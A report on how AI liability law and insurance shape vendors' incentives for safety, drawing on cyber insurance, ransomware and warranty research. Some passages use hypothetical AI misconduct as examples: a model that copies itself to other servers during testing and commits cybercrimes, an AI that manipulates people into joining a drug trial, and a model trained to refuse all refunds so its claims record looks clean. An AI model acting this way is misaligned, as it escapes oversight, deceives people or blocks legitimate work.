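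Only individuals, not businesses, can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money. Neither an airline seeking to recover mistaken refunds nor a traveller in Jake Moffatt's position seeking to recover a fare could use the directive.

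Within those limits the directive is fairly strict. A vendor can't use its contract to limit what it owes an injured person, so a cap at 12 months' fees has no effect. While it controls the software, it remains liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the injured person may only have to show that a defect is likely, which the vendor must then rebut. A developer whose defective model is part of another company's product can be liable alongside that company. Vendors have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may help them with AI behaviour that researchers don't yet understand.

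Suppose European consumers' injuries and damaged property made up 10% of the losses that the alignment work would prevent. The directive would make the vendor bear all of those. If the vendor also paid 12% of the remaining losses under its capped promise, its share of the preventable losses, f, would be about 21%, and the work would still cost the vendor more than it saved.

The EU withdrew its proposal for a second law on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Lawmakers disagree about reviving the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. One Green member compared AI with ordinary products: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

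### When offering coverage pays

Unlike liability, coverage is optional for vendors. Offering it is profitable when the profit from extra sales exceeds the costs of administration and claims, including claims from customers who would have bought the product anyway.

Suppose a vendor earns $20,000 a year on each of its 1,000 customers and is considering adding coverage at no extra charge. It expects claims to cost $8,000 per customer and administration to cost $1 million a year. Claims from existing customers plus administration would total $9 million. Each new customer would bring in $12,000 after claims, so the vendor would need 750 new customers to break even. If the coverage attracted businesses like the airline that lets its agent approve nearly anything, with expected claims of $14,000 each, it would need 1,500.

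Charging for the coverage makes this easier. At $5,000 a year, the vendor would need only 236 new customers, provided that no existing customers left because of the price.

Making the product safer also reduces the number of new customers the vendor needs. Suppose $2 million a year of alignment work would halve the expected claims. With no extra charge for coverage, the vendor would then need 438 new customers instead of 750. Because a safer product lowers the cost of coverage, offering coverage gives the vendor a reason to invest in safety. This is the most hopeful case for built-in coverage, but it requires the vendor to consider both decisions together. If a sales department offers the coverage and a separate research department never sees the claims, the vendor may not act on this incentive.

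A vendor also has to consider the customers it would lose by not offering coverage. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that copyright indemnities quickly became a competitive requirement, and report that smaller vendors have bought insurance to keep up. If the insurer requires particular safeguards, those vendors need them to win large customers. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, which hopes to profit from this arrangement.

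### Coverage as a signal of quality

A buyer who can't judge an AI agent's reliability may take the vendor's promise to pay for the agent's mistakes as evidence that it makes few. The economist Michael Spence showed in the 1970s that a signal of quality is believable when it costs a good seller less than a bad one. Warranties can be such a signal because a product that rarely fails is cheaper to guarantee.

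Suppose one vendor's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a customer a $100,000 loss, while another's has a 5% chance. Full coverage costs the first vendor $1,000 per customer and the second $5,000. If buyers will pay $3,000 more for an agent they believe to be reliable, the first vendor gains $2,000 by offering coverage, but the second would lose $2,000 by copying it, so buyers are right to treat the offer as a sign of reliability.

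Sanford Grossman took this reasoning further in 1981. The seller with the best product offers a full warranty to stand out, which makes buyers think less of sellers who don't. The seller with the next best product then offers one too, and so on. On this view, a vendor that won't cover its AI agents' mistakes in effect admits that the agents are unreliable. But Grossman's argument works best when buyers can't affect how often the product fails. The maker of an excellent AI agent might still refuse to cover it because some customers would use it recklessly.

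A less reliable vendor can profitably copy a coverage promise if the coverage costs it less than the extra price buyers pay. With a $40,000 limit, coverage would cost this vendor $2,000 per customer, while buyers pay an extra $3,000. The limit has to be above $60,000 to make copying unprofitable. Broad exclusions can make a promise just as cheap, and buyers may not notice them. An insurer that charged both vendors a flat $2,000 would let both make the promise at a profit.

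Even an unlimited promise can cost little for a vendor with few assets. If the less reliable vendor has 1,000 customers and $1 million in assets, it can collect the extra $3 million, spend it on growth and lose no more than its $1 million when the claims arrive. Insurance can solve this if the insurer examines the product and charges for the risk, because the vendor would then have to pay about $5,000 per customer in advance. Trout thinks insurers are credible judges of quality because they lose their own money when they vouch for a bad product.

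Buyers also need to compare guarantees on agents that do similar tasks. A mediocre agent that only searches documents may cost less to guarantee than an excellent one that makes payments, so a generous guarantee on the first doesn't mean it is the better agent.

### What claims leave out

A vendor that pays every valid claim may still have too little reason to prevent harm, because some harm never becomes a claim it can pay.

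A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a vendor with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion disaster. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the vendor expects to pay only $10 million (1% of $1 billion). Halving the chance of the disaster would prevent $100 million in expected harm a year but save the vendor only $5 million. Halving the size of the disaster would save the vendor nothing, because $10 billion in harm would still bankrupt it.

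Trout asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, and many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money from investors. Both have grown much larger since then, so the risk that a vendor couldn't pay a liability of that size is now mainly a concern with smaller vendors.

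A firm with limited assets may still take care, because its owners would lose future profits if it went bankrupt. Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric that takes this into account. The firm may take more care than is efficient if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, but it takes less care than its small assets alone would predict if the main threat is poor sales. A start-up that is spending its investors' money quickly and has to keep growing probably worries more about sales than about lawsuits.

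Some harms are unlikely to lead to a claim against a developer that contributed to them. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere with an election. A developer might also publish details of its model that help slower rivals catch up, and the leading companies might then hurry and take less care. If one of their products hurt someone, the victim couldn't realistically sue the developer that published the details.

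Safety research has a different problem, because companies that don't pay for it can still use the results. Suppose $50 million of research would reveal a way to prevent $40 million in losses at each of four vendors, and nobody could keep the method secret. The research would prevent $160 million in losses across the four vendors. But a vendor that paid for it alone would save at most $40 million, even if it covered every loss in full, so it would wait for somebody else to fund it.

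Weil thinks liability should be central to AI governance but accepts that it can't solve this problem. He suggests prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy to address it. The problem is probably smaller for work on a company's own model, such as testing it for a particular fault. Trout is most worried about exploratory research that might lead to entirely new ways of building safe systems.

### Cheaper ways to cut claims

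A vendor with a large claims bill wants to reduce the bill, and alignment work is only one way to do that. Suppose it covers half of its customers' $400 million in expected losses and has no insurer, so it expects to pay $200 million a year. It has four options:

| Millions of dollars a year | Cost to vendor | Fall in claims | Vendor's net saving | Harm prevented | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
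| Alignment work | 50 | 100 | 50 | 200 | 150 |
| Filter that blocks risky requests | 5 | 30 | 25 | 60 | −25 |
| New exclusion in the contract | 1 | 60 | 59 | 0 | −1 |
| Contesting more claims | 10 | 40 | 30 | 0 | −10 |

The filter makes people worse off overall because it also blocks useful work worth $80 million to customers. The exclusion and the contested claims only move losses from the vendor back to its customers, yet the exclusion saves the vendor more than the alignment work does.

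The vendor could do all four, but the shortcuts reduce what it gains from alignment work. After it adds the exclusion and contests more claims, it expects to pay $100 million of the $400 million in losses. That lowers f from 50% to 25%, and the alignment work only just pays for itself. If the vendor then adds the filter, the alignment work has fewer losses left to prevent and costs more than it saves.

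Competition partly limits these shortcuts. Customers who read the contract will pay less for a promise full of exclusions, and a vendor that disputes every claim will get a bad reputation. But reputations take time to form, and a customer may not find out what a clause means until it makes a claim.

Filters and refusals can also be part of good safety work, since developers intend a model to recognise and decline dangerous requests. But a vendor that pays for its model's mistakes may train it to refuse anything that could go wrong. For example, an agent that declines to process any refund will never promise a false one, so its claims record will look excellent.

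Insurers face the same temptation. Trout considers giving in to it the worst way for liability insurance to fail, and cites Shauhin Talesh's research, which found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits and did less to promote a healthy workplace. Strict liability leaves less room for this because a company can't escape liability by showing that it followed the usual procedures. Under negligence, an insurer that dominated the market might even oppose better safety methods, because courts tend to judge companies by industry practice and a higher standard would expose its other policyholders to more claims.

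### Why Trout expects more from insuring catastrophes

Trout offers a two-step test of whether insurance reduces harm on balance. The first is to ask how far short of the right level of care companies would fall without insurance, since insurers can't improve on a company that is already careful enough. The second is to ask whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that coverage causes.

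On a scale of care where 100 is ideal, an uninsured company might reach 60. Coverage alone would lower that to 50, but the insurer's inspections and conditions might raise it to 75, a gain of 15 over having no insurance. If the company would have reached 95 without insurance, the insurer could add at most 5 and might well make the company less careful.

Trout thinks companies already invest fairly close to the right amount in preventing most accidents that harm their own customers. Customers stop paying for an AI product that keeps giving them wrong answers, so vendors have a strong commercial reason to fix it. Results from economists' models are mixed on how much liability adds to that pressure, and Trout reports that the evidence from other industries is too.

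A developer gains few sales, however, by preventing catastrophes that harm outsiders, because they are so rare. In Trout's example, a model copies itself to other servers while its developer is still testing it, then commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. No customer has had a bad experience with the product. The new EU directive might not help the victims, since it exempts a manufacturer that never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Jahangir notes that recent incidents with AI agents have brought responsibility for harm during testing into the European debate.

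Trout gives several other reasons to expect developers to take too little care to prevent catastrophes. They are racing for market share, and start-up founders tend to be optimistic. One company's disaster could also damage the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did to nuclear power in 1979, but that company would bear only part of the loss. In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning researchers said that AI safety research should get higher priority.

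Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Trout finds that insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes increased harm and at best reduced it slightly. Insurance for rare and severe pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm.

Nuclear power is a more complicated example. After Three Mile Island, US plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Their mutual insurer, which they owned, later required membership in the institute and used its inspections to set premiums, and safety improved. But the operators already had liability insurance before the accident, from a company that, according to Trout, made a real effort to monitor them. Trout concludes that mutuals do better than insurers owned by outside investors. That may be right, although federal regulators were also putting pressure on the industry, and the accident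 had frightened everyone in it.

If Trout is right, the built-in coverage that vendors sell today may do relatively little for safety, because it mostly concerns ordinary product failures. Coverage has more to add for rare, expensive failures. Trout accepts that business customers find it very hard to evaluate the risks of using AI widely, and this weakens the argument about market pressure. An airline may notice within a week that its agent writes clumsy replies, but it could use the agent for years before a rare failure that costs $250,000.

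Trout's employer, AIUC, would benefit if more companies bought AI insurance, but it did not fund the research. The conclusions also don't always favour its business. For example, Trout finds little reason for governments to require insurance against the small and medium-sized product accidents that AIUC and similar companies cover.

### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Trout does want governments to require insurance for catastrophes. The requirement would apply only to the few companies that develop the most advanced models, and only for specified catastrophic risks, with coverage limits of about $2 billion or more. Insurers couldn't exclude critical infrastructure failures or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, although most policies now do. Developers also couldn't insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

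Trout contrasts this with a broad requirement for many companies to carry about $100 million in coverage for all sorts of harm. Insurers would probably compete for that business with little research, exclude catastrophes wherever they could, and wait for claims to learn what to charge. The largest developers would use their captive insurers, and very little would change.

Perhaps no insurer would want to sell the coverage that the narrower mandate requires. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of coverage, and would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Governments would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual. If developers didn't form one, governments could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint pool, which would probably charge more.

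A mutual could solve part of the research problem. In the earlier example, no vendor would spend $50 million on research that saved it only $40 million. A mutual that bore the losses of all four vendors would save $160 million, so it would have good reason to fund the research. Trout concedes that a mutual would still have no reason to fund speculative new kinds of AI unrelated to its members' existing products.

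The mutual would also need a way to reward safety. Trout acknowledges that insurers may be able to price AI risk only by crude measures, such as a company's size and the industries it sells to. A developer could then lower its premium by selling less, but not by making its products safer. In the investment condition, r would be close to 100% for the insured losses. The mutual would have to use its other powers, such as refusing to cover developers that lack certain safeguards, much as cyber insurers require customers to log in with more than a password.

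Weil relies more on the courts. Nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, so Weil would have courts award punitive damages, beyond the victims' own losses, when a smaller accident shows that something far worse could have happened. In Weil's hypothetical example, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to find volunteers and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The court would make the company pay for those injuries and for the risk that a more capable system with the same tendency to deceive might have caused an uninsurable disaster.

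Punitive damages for near misses work only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the damages could account for harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. With only ten, the damages would account for far less, and developers would still have too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Courts would also need a method for estimating the size of a catastrophe that never happened, and Weil considers developing such a method a priority for safety researchers.

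Weil and Trout disagree about whether to cap AI developers' liability. US law caps the liability of nuclear plants, and Weil argues that a cap makes sense for getting compensation to victims but not for preventing catastrophes. Trout has supported limited liability and thinks that, above a high enough amount, more liability would hardly change how much developers spend on safety.

Trout also doubts that a shortage of assets is the main reason large developers take too little care. If OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident, Trout wouldn't expect their chief executives, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, to act much differently. This is only an intuition, but if competing for market share matters that much more to them than possible losses, larger expected claims would change their safety spending less than the investment condition predicts.

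## What cyber insurance shows about buyers, care and insurers' influence

Cyber insurance pays some of the costs of hacking, such as lawsuits after a data breach, lost business while computers are down, and ransoms. Insurers have sold it as a separate product since the late 1990s. Researchers have since looked for adverse selection and moral hazard among its buyers, and debated whether insurers make those buyers more secure.

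Cyber insurance resembles AI coverage. An insurer can't easily see how well a company protects its systems, and attackers change their methods quickly, much as AI vendors change their models. Companies in every industry also depend on the same few suppliers, so a fault in Windows or Amazon's cloud could hit thousands of policyholders at once.

But a company normally buys cyber insurance separately from its software, so the insurer pays the claims while only the software maker can repair the software. Most cyber losses begin with an outside attacker, who can look for insured victims and demand more money from them. An AI agent can cause a loss without being attacked, for example by wrongly promising a refund.

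### Do firms with more coverage have more losses?

In 2000 the economists Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié set out a test for hidden information in insurance. The researcher uses everything the insurer knows about each customer to predict how much coverage the customer will buy and whether the customer will have a loss. If customers who buy more coverage than predicted also tend to have more losses than predicted, they probably know or do something that the insurer can't see.

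The test has to account for everything the insurer knows about buyers, because the insurer can already charge for differences it can see. Leaving something out can make the test find adverse selection that isn't there. For example, Puelz and Snow reported adverse selection in car insurance in 1994, but Dionne, Gouriéroux and Vanasse later concluded that the result probably came from an incomplete model.

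Chiappori and Salanié found no significant difference in accident rates between young French drivers who bought comprehensive coverage and similar drivers who bought the legal minimum. Cohen, using an Israeli insurer's records, found that new customers who chose a low deductible had more accidents than those who chose a higher one. *Testing for Adverse Selection*, a review of such studies, reports a correlation between coverage and risk in some markets but not others, and sometimes only in some groups of policies within a market.

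A positive result doesn't reveal whether the cause is adverse selection or moral hazard. Suppose researchers compare firms that buy cyber insurance with similar firms that don't, and record each group's yearly chance of a breach:

| | Buyers, if they had no coverage | Buyers, with coverage | Firms that don't buy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Riskier firms buy | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Buyers become careless | 3% | 6% | 3% |
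| Careful firms buy, then relax | 2% | 3% | 3% |

The researchers see only the last two columns, so they can't tell the first two rows apart. In the third row, the test finds nothing, even though coverage has raised the buyers' risk by half.

### Insured firms and data breaches

*Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023) comes fairly close to running this test on cyber insurance. It covers large US public companies and uses security ratings from SecurityScorecard, which assesses companies from the outside by checking for problems such as unpatched software and exposed network ports. After adjusting for the rating, size, industry and finances, the study finds that the odds of a breach were about 2.6 times as high for insured companies as for uninsured ones.

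That estimate is very imprecise. It is based on 547 observations, and its standard error implies a 95% range from 1.03 times (almost no difference) to 6.6 times.

The study may also have misidentified which companies had insurance. Oyima-Antseleve counted a company as insured if its annual report said so, or if a cybersecurity term appeared within ten words of "insurance". A company that warned investors its insurance might not cover a breach could therefore count as insured, and companies that expect breaches probably write more such warnings. The study also lacks the answers companies gave on their insurance applications, so it can't compare companies that looked alike to an insurer.

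Insured companies may also discover and report more breaches, because their policies can pay for investigators and lawyers. The security rating had almost no relationship with breaches in this analysis, even though SecurityScorecard says companies with its lowest grade are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as companies with its highest. If the analysis couldn't detect a difference that large, its result on insurance deserves little weight. It doesn't show whether insured companies were riskier or better protected than others.

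In the United States, standalone cyber policies have had higher loss ratios (the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims) than cyber coverage packaged with other business insurance. This is another hint of selection, since companies that expect trouble may seek out a dedicated policy while others accept whatever comes in the package. If so, coverage built into an AI product might attract a safer mix of customers than a separate AI policy. But the loss ratios could also differ because standalone policies cover more or because insurers charged too little for them.

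### Security spending

Oyima-Antseleve concludes that companies substitute insurance for security spending. Companies don't usually report what they spend on security, so Oyima-Antseleve looks instead at research and development spending and at selling, general and administrative costs. The second category includes computer systems but also much else, such as advertising and executives' pay.

Among lower-spending companies without insurance, those with worse security ratings spent slightly more on selling and administration and on research and development. Oyima-Antseleve reads this as uninsured companies strengthening their defences while insured ones rely on their policies, but the study's estimates barely support that reading. The increase in selling and administrative costs at insured companies was about 85% as large as at uninsured ones, and the increase in research and development spending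 was slightly larger at insured companies. Neither difference was close to statistical significance.

Companies may have weak reasons to spend on security whether or not they have insurance. Oyima-Antseleve gives the example of the US retailer Target, whose 2013 breach affected 40 million customers and cost it $252 million at first. Insurance paid $90 million and tax deductions saved another $57 million. The remaining $105 million was roughly 0.1% of a year's sales. Even without the insurance payment, the loss would have been small for a company that size.

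Small firms have more at stake. The trade publication SecurityBrief reports that payouts cover, on average, close to 70% of small and medium-sized firms' incident costs. The firms bear the other 30% or so, which gives them some reason to be careful.

Insurance can also change what a company does after an attack. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* uses a theoretical model to compare the same firm with and without cyber insurance. In most cases, the insured firm does less to prevent a breach but more to limit the damage afterwards, partly because the policy helps pay for that work. An AI customer with coverage might likewise test an agent less before using it but correct its mistakes sooner, if the coverage paid for the correction.

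### Do insured victims pay more ransom?

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them, often after stealing copies that they threaten to publish. Researchers can observe whether the company pays, and an insurer may bear much of the cost.

Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics*, studied attacks on companies between 2019 and 2022. Most of their cases came from the Dutch police, and others came from a private incident response company, which helps victims recover. The raw difference between insured and uninsured victims is large:

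| | Uninsured | Insured |
|---|---:|---:|
| Victims | 307 | 75 |
| Paid a ransom | 24% | 44% |
| Average payment by those who paid | €133,000 | €708,000 |

They then modelled the decision in two steps, first whether the victim paid and then how much. The model adjusted for backups, stolen data, revenue, the year, and whether the case came from the police or the response company. After adjustment, insured victims were no more likely to pay than uninsured victims, but when they did pay, they paid about 2.8 times as much.

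Adjusting for the response company may hide part of insurance's effect. Victims in the company's records paid in 52% of cases, compared with 21% of those who appeared only in police files. Insurers often encourage their customers to hire such a company. If insurance leads victims to expert help, and the experts make a deal more likely, a model that compares only victims with the same kind of help will miss that effect. But the worst-hit victims may be the ones who hire experts, so leaving out the adjustment could overstate the effect of insurance.

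Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same 481 incidents in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, so their results are not an independent check. They divided each negotiation into stages and again found no direct link between insurance and whether victims paid. Victims who used an incident response company were more likely to negotiate and to get a discount, and victims who negotiated or got a discount were more likely to pay. Insured victims got smaller discounts, which fits the finding that they paid more.

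Attackers could be causing some of this difference. Meurs and colleagues cite evidence that ransomware groups search a victim's files for its insurance policy, and a criminal who finds one has little reason to lower the ransom. But companies that depend heavily on their computers may also be more likely to buy insurance, and would pay more to get their files back even without it. The study is observational, so it can't separate these explanations.

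They also suggest why insurance might lead to larger ransom payments without making them more common. Cyber policies often cover lost business as well as ransoms. Suppose a company can either rebuild its systems and lose €300,000 of business, or pay a €400,000 ransom. Without insurance, it rebuilds. If a policy covers 90% of either cost, rebuilding costs the company €30,000 and paying the ransom costs it €40,000, so it still rebuilds. If the policy covers 90% of the ransom but no lost business, rebuilding costs €300,000 and paying costs €40,000, so the company pays the ransom.

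The same reasoning applies to AI products. Suppose a vendor covers an airline for refunds its AI agent gives by mistake, but not for business lost while the agent is switched off. The airline then has an incentive to leave a faulty agent running. Covering the lost business as well would weaken that incentive.

Experts also disagree about whether insured victims pay ransoms more often, according to *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and MacColl, 2023), which draws on interviews with 65 professionals and a UK survey of businesses. The paper argues that both sides can be right, depending on how badly the attack interrupts business, how hard the systems are to restore, and whether the criminals have stolen sensitive data.

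RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, also found no evidence that cyber insurance was driving the ransomware epidemic by encouraging victims to pay. But insurers hadn't made their customers more disciplined about paying either, according to RUSI's *No evidence organizations with cyberinsurance more likely to pay ransom* (2023).

### From questionnaires to required controls

Early supporters of cyber insurance expected it to improve security through prices. As *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (2006) explains, an insurer would examine each applicant, put it in a risk class and give a discount to firms with better security. The examination would address adverse selection by revealing which firms were riskier, and the discount would address moral hazard by giving all of them a reason to improve.

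In practice, insurers relied mainly on questionnaires that asked applicants whether they encrypted their data, updated their software promptly and had a plan for responding to an attack. Oyima-Antseleve cites a 2019 study by Romanosky and colleagues, which found that insurers gathered only basic information about a company's technology, such as the number of its computers.

The Dutch data show how little a yes-or-no answer can reveal. Of the victims whose backups Meurs and colleagues could classify, 104 had none and 287 had some. About 27% of the first group paid a ransom, and so did 29% of the second. A question about whether a company had backups would have been useless for predicting payment. The useful question was whether the backups worked:

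| Backups | Victims | Paid a ransom |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 104 | 27% |
| Some, but not recoverable | 78 | 58% |
| Partly recoverable | 87 | 28% |
| Fully recoverable | 122 | 11% |

Fully recoverable backups remained strongly associated with not paying a ransom after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Victims with useless backups may have paid most often because they already had valuable data. More than half of the victims with backups couldn't restore everything, yet many of them might honestly have answered "yes" if an insurance application asked whether they had backups. An AI vendor that asks customers whether a person reviews their agent's work could have the same problem.

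Insurers became stricter after ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. Many doubled or tripled premiums, and some excluded ransomware. In 2021 figures that Oyima-Antseleve cites, 74% of organisations reported higher premiums and 43% higher deductibles. The US market still grew, from $1.4 billion in premiums in 2015 to $6.5 billion in 2021. *Cyber insurers are part of the solution to ransomware* (2022), by the Geneva Association, an association of insurers, says that ransomware had hurt insurers' underwriting results.

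Insurers also began to require certain controls before they would sell a policy. The best known is multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, to the usual password. Many insurers also require endpoint detection, software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of an intruder. An insurer that requires a control only has to decide that a company without it is too risky to cover, which is easier than calculating how much the control should lower the premium.

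RUSI reported growing evidence that insurance was raising minimum security standards, especially among small and medium-sized firms. Some organisations that couldn't meet insurers' new requirements had trouble buying suitable insurance. Insured firms may therefore look better protected both because some improved their security and because insurers turned weaker firms away. If so, a simple comparison of insured and uninsured firms would overstate how much insurance improved security.

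There is less evidence on which controls reduce claims. A survey of Israeli firms suggests that adopting more security controls lowers the chance of a breach, and the Dutch data suggest that working backups help firms avoid paying. But insurers often can't learn from their own claims which safeguards failed, because they may not know which ones were in place during the attack.

Insurers also find it harder to keep strict requirements when prices fall and they compete for customers. An insurer that insists on an inconvenient security control may lose the sale to one that doesn't. *Insurance and enterprise*, which draws on interviews with people in the industry, argues that insurers govern risk to support business, not to achieve security for its own sake. Because tight underwriting loses them customers, they have put much of their effort into limiting losses after an attack.

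Insurers seem to have kept requiring basic controls after the years of highest prices. Accounts from 2026 still describe multi-factor authentication as a common condition of coverage, but they don't show how carefully insurers check for it. Geneva Association (2026) calls cyber insurance "under-realised" as a way of governing security. CSIS is harsher, arguing that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification it needed to control risk.

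### The case that insurers would do little for AI safety

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), insurance law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy researcher Josephine Wolff use this history to argue against relying on liability to make AI safe. They expect AI companies to insure against any new liability, just as retailers bought cyber insurance after states made them report data breaches. Liability would then improve safety only if insurers rewarded safer companies, and they don't expect insurers to do that.

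According to Schwarcz and Wolff, US officials once hoped that cyber insurers would see from their claims which controls worked, offer discounts for them, and update their advice every year, much faster than a government could change a regulation. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff say it never produced a set of proven practices with discounts for adopting them.

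One reason was that insurers lacked data. For years US companies had to report breaches of personal data but few other attacks, and they had good reasons to keep the rest secret. Attackers also changed their methods, so one year's claims might not predict the next year's. The ransomware losses surprised insurers for both reasons. AI incidents are often just as easy to hide. If a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never find out that AI played a part.

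Insurers also had trouble assessing companies' security. A company may encrypt its data badly, or require multi-factor authentication but forget some old accounts, and a questionnaire will miss both. A proper examination takes time and experts. Schwarcz and Wolff write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that brokers and customers press insurers to keep assessments short. Most insurers therefore set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and industry. A company that spends more on security pays about the same premium, so the insurer gets much of the benefit.

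To reward safety, an insurer has to know which precautions reduce risk. Schwarcz and Wolff note that cyber insurers lack good evidence on which controls work best, and that there is even less agreement on AI beyond general ideas such as audits and testing. Insurers cause part of this problem. The lawyers they provide after an attack sometimes avoid recording which safeguards were in place, because the victim's opponents could use that record in court. Without the record, the insurer can't learn from the attack how to prevent others.

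Correlated losses make insurers even more cautious. They have limited how much cyber coverage they sell and excluded some state-sponsored attacks. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurer refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war, but a New Jersey court sided with Merck. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar limits on AI coverage because so many businesses depend on a few models. An AI company might then ignore the risk of a disaster that its insurer won't cover and that the company couldn't afford to pay for.

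They conclude that insurers would mostly help AI companies limit their liability, perhaps by supplying lawyers or requiring safeguards that look good in court. They favor having governments require testing and incident reports before disasters happen. The United States didn't pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, and they think a similar delay with AI would waste another decade.

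Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for crashes by self-driving cars, which insurers could probably learn to price because they are visible and frequent enough to count. They also accept that insurers can cover narrow performance guarantees. They acknowledge that AI failures are more often accidental than cyberattacks are, which could in theory make them easier to predict, but they doubt this will help much while the technology changes so quickly.

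### What their critics say

Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have begun to solve the information problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and get data from cloud providers, rather than relying on an annual questionnaire. They have also agreed on basic controls such as multi-factor authentication, which Trout takes as evidence that some safeguards stay useful even when threats change.

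Trout also thinks Schwarcz and Wolff overstate the problem of missing data, since every new risk begins without any. Nuclear insurers in the 1970s had very few accidents to learn from, but they estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years. Deliberately attacking an AI system to see how it fails is also much cheaper than doing the same to a nuclear plant.

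Trout thinks even a premium based only on size can do some good, because a company that deploys its AI more widely pays in advance for some of the extra risk. Trout also says, without giving figures, that cyber insurance is profitable and its overall loss ratios are under control. But an insurer can make money by charging enough on average, even if its customers' security stays the same.

Trout largely agrees with the sceptics about lawyers, and describes cases in which lawyers kept outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the customer. Trout proposes changing the law so that hiding a failure brings no advantage. After US states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery also contributed to the fall.

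Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, thinks insurers can improve safety by refusing to cover AI, because businesses that lose coverage will want safer systems and vendors will develop clearer standards to win them back. Riedenstein argues that insurers' nervousness about hacking helped make multi-factor authentication standard in the same way. So far, insurers seem better at withdrawing coverage than at setting standards. According to CSIS, The Information reported in April 2026 that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies.

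The two sides agree that companies should disclose more about AI failures and safeguards. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) also argues that disclosure rules could expand the range of AI risks that insurers can price and manage. Cyber insurers seem to have raised the minimum level of security among their customers, which supports Trout's view, but they gave firms that already met the minimum little reason to do better, which supports Schwarcz and Wolff's.

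Their disagreement about AI depends largely on whether insurers will pay for serious testing, and built-in coverage lowers the cost of testing relative to premiums. Suppose a thorough test of an AI agent costs $100,000. No insurer would spend that on a single airline paying a $10,500 premium. But if the vendor insures all 1,000 of its customers together, the premiums total $10.5 million and the test costs less than 1% of that. An insurer could afford to repeat it after every major update. But the test would not check the permissions each airline gives the agent, so the insurer would still have to rely on something like a questionnaire for those.

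Schwarcz and Wolff's argument is also weaker when a vendor pays claims itself, because a safer product then saves the vendor money even if nobody has worked out the right premium. But a vendor that passes the claims to an insurer that bases premiums on revenue is in much the same position as a company with cyber insurance.

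## Security products and cars that are sold with coverage

Some security companies promise to pay customers when their own product fails. Unlike a cyber insurer, these companies can also repair the product. The UK's Cyber Essentials certificate and some cars that drive or park themselves also come with coverage.

### What security companies promised

At the Black Hat security conference in 2014, WhiteHat Security, which audited customers' software, promised to refund a hacked customer's fees and pay up to $250,000 of its breach costs. It doubled that limit the next year. *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) lists 14 vendors that had made similar promises, with limits between $50,000 and $5 million.

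The warranties usually covered less than the announcements suggested. *Cyber warranties* (Woods and Moore, 2020) compared 15 warranties on security products. Ten only promised to repair or replace a faulty product. A customer whose router let in a hacker might get a new router but nothing for the stolen data. Four of the other five covered some of the customer's own costs after an attack, such as hiring investigators and notifying the people affected, and the fifth covered only ransoms. None covered regulators' fines or claims by third parties.

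Even the broader warranties had large exclusions. A company that reviewed source code paid only if the attacker used a known vulnerability, which it defined partly by listing 122 vulnerabilities. A backup company did not cover breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords. A monitoring company covered only attacks by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and patient hackers who often work for governments. Woods and Moore find this strange, since ordinary attacks should be easier for the product to detect.

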